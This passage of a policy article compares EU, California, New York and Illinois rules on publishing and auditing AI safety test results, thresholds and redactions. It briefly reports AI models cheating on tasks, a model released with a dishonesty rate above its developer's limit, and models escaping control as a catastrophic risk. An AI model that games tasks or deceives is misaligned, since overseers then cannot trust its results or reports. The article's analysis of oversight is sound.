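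These problems affect a developer's own tests just as much, so they are no reason to prefer a developer's pass to an outsider's result. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, agrees that nobody can easily say whether current evaluations are sufficient, but he still counts their results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Despite his caution, Mallen thinks the tests provide fairly strong evidence that when today's models cheat on a task, they aren't doing it to serve some long-term goal beyond that task.

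## What the law requires developers to publish or have audited

Illinois is the only American state that will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, and the audits don't begin until 2028. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to publish summaries of their results on severe risks, but none requires them to publish failure rates, test scores or threshold values. The European Union asks for much more detail, but mostly in confidence.

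The table compares the four sets of rules. A redaction is a passage that the developer blacks out before publishing a document.

| Rules | What the public gets | Must the developer state its threshold? | Who can see the unredacted version? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary, in some cases | Yes, to the regulator | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission |
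| California, SB 53 | A summary of results | It must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds | No outsider has a right to it | The Attorney General, by suing |
| New York, RAISE Act | A summary of results | As in California, but "in detail" | No outsider has a right to it | A new state office, and the Attorney General by suing |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A summary of results and a redacted audit report | As in California | The auditor | An independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General by suing |

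The three state laws cover only catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. This definition excludes child safety and self-harm, so Google could drop the child-safety pass from its system cards without breaking any of the three laws' disclosure rules.

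The duty to summarise results also applies only to large developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A smaller company with an equally powerful model has to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but doesn't have to publish safety results.

### The European model report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks (risks large enough to affect society as a whole). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. The independent experts who led drafting of its safety chapter call the Code "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to meet the Act's requirements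 in some other way.

Under the safety chapter, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. It must define the tiers in measurable terms, based at least on what the model can do, and allow a safety margin. The developer chooses where each tier begins, but a level described only in words, like Google's "additional expected harm at severe scale" for cyberattacks, would have to be tied to something measurable to satisfy this rule.

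The developer then explains its decision in a model report. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, signatories must give this report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before they put a model on the market. The report covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks. The AI Office can therefore see the argument for a release, which readers of a system card often have to guess.

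Signatories publish a summarised version for the public only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and need to describe the results only in general terms. A European customer might therefore read that a model is in an acceptable tier, while officials in Brussels have the score and the limit.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out later, so the Commission could already ask Google for the model's alert threshold on machine-learning research, where it scored 1.27 and stayed below the threshold. Google would have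 to answer, but the Commission would have to protect any trade secrets in the reply.

In 2025, CSET described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on this chapter and secondarily on Californian law. The choice makes sense because the state laws list the subjects a framework must cover but give developers little guidance on what to write about each.

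### What California counts as a result

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They can include this information in a system card.

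A large developer now has to publish its report before or when it makes a model available. This rule would have changed the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose system card came out 22 days after the model. The law exempts models that outsiders receive mainly to develop or evaluate them, but that exemption would be hard to apply to a model offered to every user of a free service, even if the model is labelled "experimental".

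The law would have changed the content of the card much less. It doesn't define "summary" or require one to include numbers. A developer could argue that "not reached" summarises the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the text doesn't clearly rule this out.

A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. These rules don't apply to a score that the developer never put in its summary, so it doesn't have to explain leaving the score out.

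The ban on false statements is more useful to readers. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and a large developer must not make one about whether it has followed its framework. If Google reported that a model was below an alert threshold it had crossed, the Attorney General could sue. The word "misleading" might also cover some true statements, such as a company's report of a pass that it obtained by quietly raising its threshold the day before. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

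SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 with a dishonesty rate above the limit in its framework, it broke only its own rule, because the law did not yet apply at the time.

The law also protects employees who report a breach, since outsiders will rarely see the evidence of one. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An employee who knows that a model failed could therefore expose a false pass even though the public never sees the score.

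California has also considered bills on who should do the checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 provided for private organisations chosen by the state to certify AI models, and AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors.

### New York's power to ask for more

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments brought the law closer to California's.

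The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A regulator could cite "in detail" to object to a framework that merely promises "appropriate" thresholds, but the phrase doesn't clearly require a developer to publish each value.

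More importantly, New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out its law. The office may adopt rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could therefore propose, without new legislation, that developers give the score, the number of test cases and the limit with every claim to be below a threshold, though a developer might challenge such a rule in court. California's law gives no agency a comparable power over transparency reports.

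New York and Illinois can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If all three states sued a company for breaking its framework for the first time, the penalties could total $3 million. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, a hundred times the combined state maximum for a first violation. If such a company expected to earn $50 million from releasing a model a month earlier, the state penalties alone would give it little reason to wait, though a public lawsuit might cost it far more than the fine.

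### Illinois and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it mostly follows the laws of California and New York but is unique in requiring an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The law doesn't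 specify whether the auditor can test the model.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by these offices from public records requests, although it gives them no clear right to obtain one. In an ordinary year, the auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees both the score and the threshold.

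Illinois also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help researchers collect results from many companies, but they won't get any more detail than the summaries contain, which may be only that a model passed.

The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

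### Following a framework and having a good one

Illinois requires an auditor to check whether a company followed its framework, but not whether the limits in the framework are strict enough. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The law firm Akerman says the audits determine whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols" and that the law leaves it to the public to judge the developers.

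In an invented example, two companies test their models with the same 200 questions about problems in a biology laboratory. Human experts answer 40% of the questions correctly. Each company's framework requires extra safeguards for models that score above its threshold, and both companies release their models without those safeguards.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for extra safeguards | 80% | 40% |
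| Model's score | 70% | 43% |
| Did the company follow its framework? | Yes | No |
| Is the threshold cautious? | No, it is twice the experts' score | Yes, it equals the experts' score |

An auditor can check Company A's records and truthfully certify that it complied, because it ran the test and its model scored 70%, below the 80% threshold it had set months earlier. But if the test is a fair guide to danger, that threshold is inadequate, because a model could do far better than the experts without triggering the safeguards. Company B would receive a report of a material deviation, so a reader who saw only the audit results would trust Company A more, even though Company B's model is less capable and its rule is safer.

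Compliance audits are still useful. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had moved a threshold after seeing the score, tested a different version from the one it released, or left failed tests out of its summary. Outsiders can seldom detect these from a system card. If xAI had published only a pass for Grok Code Fast 1, an audit would also have caught the breach.

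To certify that a threshold is adequate, an auditor needs something to compare it with. METR judged for itself whether Anthropic's evidence supported a claim of very low risk, but another expert might have decided differently. An auditor could judge Company A's threshold more consistently if a public standard capped thresholds on this kind of test at the experts' score.

The state laws leave some room for such standards, since a framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a developer promised in its framework to follow a standard with numerical limits, an Illinois auditor would have to check those limits too. But the law doesn't require that promise, and a framework could explain why the developer had decided against it.

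### The White House accord and Congress

Six companies promised the White House in a September 2026 accord that they would work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor could not be fined under it.

President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Government reviewers may learn more from it than the public does.

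Congress could go further with *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill dated 22 July. One of its definitions depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large both are. A model could stay below every threshold its developer had set and still fail this test, if its benefits were small and the thresholds were lax. The comparison would be hard to make, since nobody can yet give a reliable probability for most of the disasters in question.

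Without a federal law, the three state laws could serve as a national standard, because a company that has to publish a report for California has little reason to write a different one for Texas. OpenAI has endorsed this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Congress could also override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the states without imposing duties of its own, American readers would have only what companies chose to publish.

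A federal law that didn't override state laws would have less effect on disclosure than one that did. California and New York may let companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, but only for reporting incidents. Illinois may accept a federal substitute for its whole law if the substitute also requires equivalent independent audits. A voluntary review or accord wouldn't meet that condition.

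### Should the law build on companies' own limits?

In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some companies' reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public, so it made the existing practice compulsory. This approach has advantages, because companies know their models better than any agency does and can revise a test in weeks when models outgrow it. The law defines a frontier model by a single figure for computing power. That definition may soon be out of date, so California requires officials to reconsider it every year. A legal limit on biology scores would probably need revising more often.

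Laws that build on company frameworks also make the companies' promises legally binding. Signatories of the Seoul commitments could break them without legal consequences, but a large developer that breaks its published framework can now be sued in California. The developer can't avoid this by changing the framework in secret, because it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

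A drawback of SB 53 is that a company can avoid violations by promising less or making its promises vaguer. In June 2026, six months after the law took effect, xAI replaced its numerical limits with a judgement of "acceptable" risk, which made a violation much harder for the Attorney General to prove. The law may have had nothing to do with the change.

Limits set by government would remove this reward and apply equally to every company. They would also give people outside the companies a say in risks that they share. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he warned against letting a few actors "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to Capitol News Illinois. But developers still choose their own thresholds under that law. A serious weakness of government limits is that officials could choose a bad test or a lenient limit, and companies could then cite the law as proof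 that their models were safe.

For severe risks, I would not expect any legislature to choose good numerical limits while researchers still disagree about what the tests measure.

 

A government can require developers to set a numerical limit without choosing the number itself. It could make each developer state its limit before testing and publish it with the result, or give both to a regulator where publication would help attackers. The EU's demand for measurable tiers goes partway toward this, and New York's new office could also move in this direction. Companies could still revise their tests, but they could no longer rely on a vague framework for protection, and critics could compare Company A's 80% limit with Company B's 40%.
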